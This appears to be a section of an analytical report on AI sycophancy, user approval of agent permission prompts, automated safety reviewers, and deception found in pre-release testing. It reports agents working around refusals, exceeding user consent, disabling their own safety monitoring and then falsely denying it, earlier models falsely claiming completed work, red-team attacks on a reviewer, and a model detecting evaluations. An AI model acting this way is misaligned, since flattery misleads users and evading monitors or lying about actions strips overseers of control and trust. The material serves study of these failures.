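OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025. The company said that changing the system prompt had limited effect on sycophancy, and this time it also changed the training, scoring the model's replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard version. In early trials with real users, the rate of sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

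These are large improvements, and the figures from real use are the more convincing ones. But OpenAI both trained the model against a measure of sycophancy and reported the results. If it used similar graders for training and testing, the training would not have corrected any flattery the graders missed, and the test would not have counted it.

Outside researchers found a smaller improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested both models through ChatGPT's ordinary chat window. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The study also tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's API in August and October 2025, and the results reversed between the two tests, which suggests that measurements of a live product can go out of date within months.

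Across the industry, there is little sign of a steady decline in sycophancy. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 to 1.83 between two generations, then fell to 1.48 in the next. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend after 2024. Gubailovsky (2026), in the Russian news article *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More*, describes a Stanford study in which researchers retested 50 known quirks of language models on 20 models released since mid-2024. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown stronger.

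The results differ partly because the studies used different tests. Conlon and Schwardmann rated each model's first reply, whereas *FIGS* (2026) followed eight recent models through longer conversations and found that 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply. *FIGS* also tested a simple fix, which was to instruct the models to put accuracy first. The instruction reduced sycophancy in all eight models but also made all eight more likely to withhold validation that the user deserved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra withheld deserved validation in 0.9% of the relevant conversations without the instruction and 15.5% with it.

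Some evidence on the effects of flattery and the demand for it is encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions with or without a chatbot's advice. The advice favoured what people were already inclined to do, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, apparently because it also contained useful information. Making the chatbot more sycophantic led people to rate it slightly less useful. This fits the laboratory evidence that people like flattery only up to a point, and it suggests that competition for users need not make chatbots ever more flattering.

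Competition can still undo a fix. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told all OpenAI staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, so its average ratings would hardly change however badly the chatbot treated them. The reported cases do not show that ChatGPT singled out susceptible users, as the chatbot did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, and they cannot show how many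 of the crises would have happened anyway.

### A model for the voters

Also in April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and announced that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 in user votes on Chatbot Arena, which put it near the top. However, the score belonged to an experimental chat version, not the one developers could download. Users soon noticed that the experimental version wrote long answers full of emojis.

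Meta had labelled the version as experimental and replied that it tries out many custom variants. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said Meta should have made it clearer that Meta had customised this version to suit human preferences. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, revised its policies and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked far lower.

In this case the developer, rather than a training algorithm alone, tailored the model to the voters. The gap between the two rankings suggests that style can raise approval considerably. It does not show that voters preferred worse answers, and the two versions may have differed in other ways. Wen and colleagues' training run, which used Chatbot Arena data, is more direct evidence of a gap between approval and accuracy.

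### Clicking "approve"

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, but that figure does not show whether they would notice a dangerous request. Anthropic tested this in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if approval becomes a habit.

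The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also promoting a product that replaces these prompts. But independent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

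Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but they approve single commands more readily. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped checking each step and started watching the work as a whole. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns developers against reading repeated approvals as trust, since users may approve out of fatigue or pressure to deliver.

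Developers have responded by handing most of these decisions to other models. OpenAI reported on its alignment blog that a sizeable minority of internal users of its coding agent, Codex, allowed every command that began with "python". OpenAI introduced a mode in which a separate agent reviews requests to act outside a restricted area. Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers.

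An automatic reviewer avoids human fatigue, but it still makes mistakes. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the reviewer let 17% through. It had usually recognised the danger in these cases but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The company tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic also hides Claude's explanations from the reviewer so that Claude cannot talk it into a bad decision.

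Another patch worked better and clearly generalised beyond the examples that prompted it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the reviewer and showed Anthropic some of the attacks that worked. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer now caught about half of the attacks in this set that it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. However, the attacks were artificial, and the reviewer was not itself searching for ways round the patch.

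After a refusal, an agent can also look for another way to do the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents do this by design, and that it feels like overreach when the user objected to the aim and not just the step. Such a workaround is a nearest unblocked strategy that can appear during use, without further training. Anthropic instructs Claude not to work around a block, and brings in the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

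### Permission that nobody gave

OpenAI has described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign", the result of an agent being too persistent with its task, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

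The benign explanation is plausible. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to treat anything in its way as an obstacle, and Anthropic's reviewer also mistook vague instructions for consent. The false denial is harder to explain as persistence, but it doesn't prove that the model planned to escape oversight. A model may deny something simply because denials have scored well. Researchers would have to repeat the task while changing one thing at a time, such as whether the monitoring interfered with the work, to tell these explanations apart.

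By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Such cases prove that failures can get past a company's ordinary safeguards in real use, which no simulation can prove. But calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many tasks the agents performed and how many failures went unnoticed or unpublished. The number of published cases could rise because agents are behaving worse, people are using them more, or the company is looking harder for failures.

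Larger datasets from real use are also hard to interpret. Among the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference may not be due to the mode, because users chose it themselves, and those who approve commands by hand may do riskier work.

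### A release that testing stopped

Developers have had some success in reducing deception as well as flattery. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes claimed to have done things it had not done. OpenAI trained the reasoning version of GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In OpenAI's tests with broken browsing tools, the share of deceptive answers fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for the new model. On coding tasks, it fell from 47% to 17%. Byrnes had expected developers to correct o3's dishonesty without new ideas, and these results support his prediction.

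In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Neither account establishes which part of the training was responsible.

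OpenAI released the flattering update in 2025 despite its testers' doubts, so its later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that its checks had become stricter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) confirms that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that same month.

Tests can stop a release only if the model misbehaves during testing. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that passes a test after a patch may therefore have learned to behave well only when it suspects a test.
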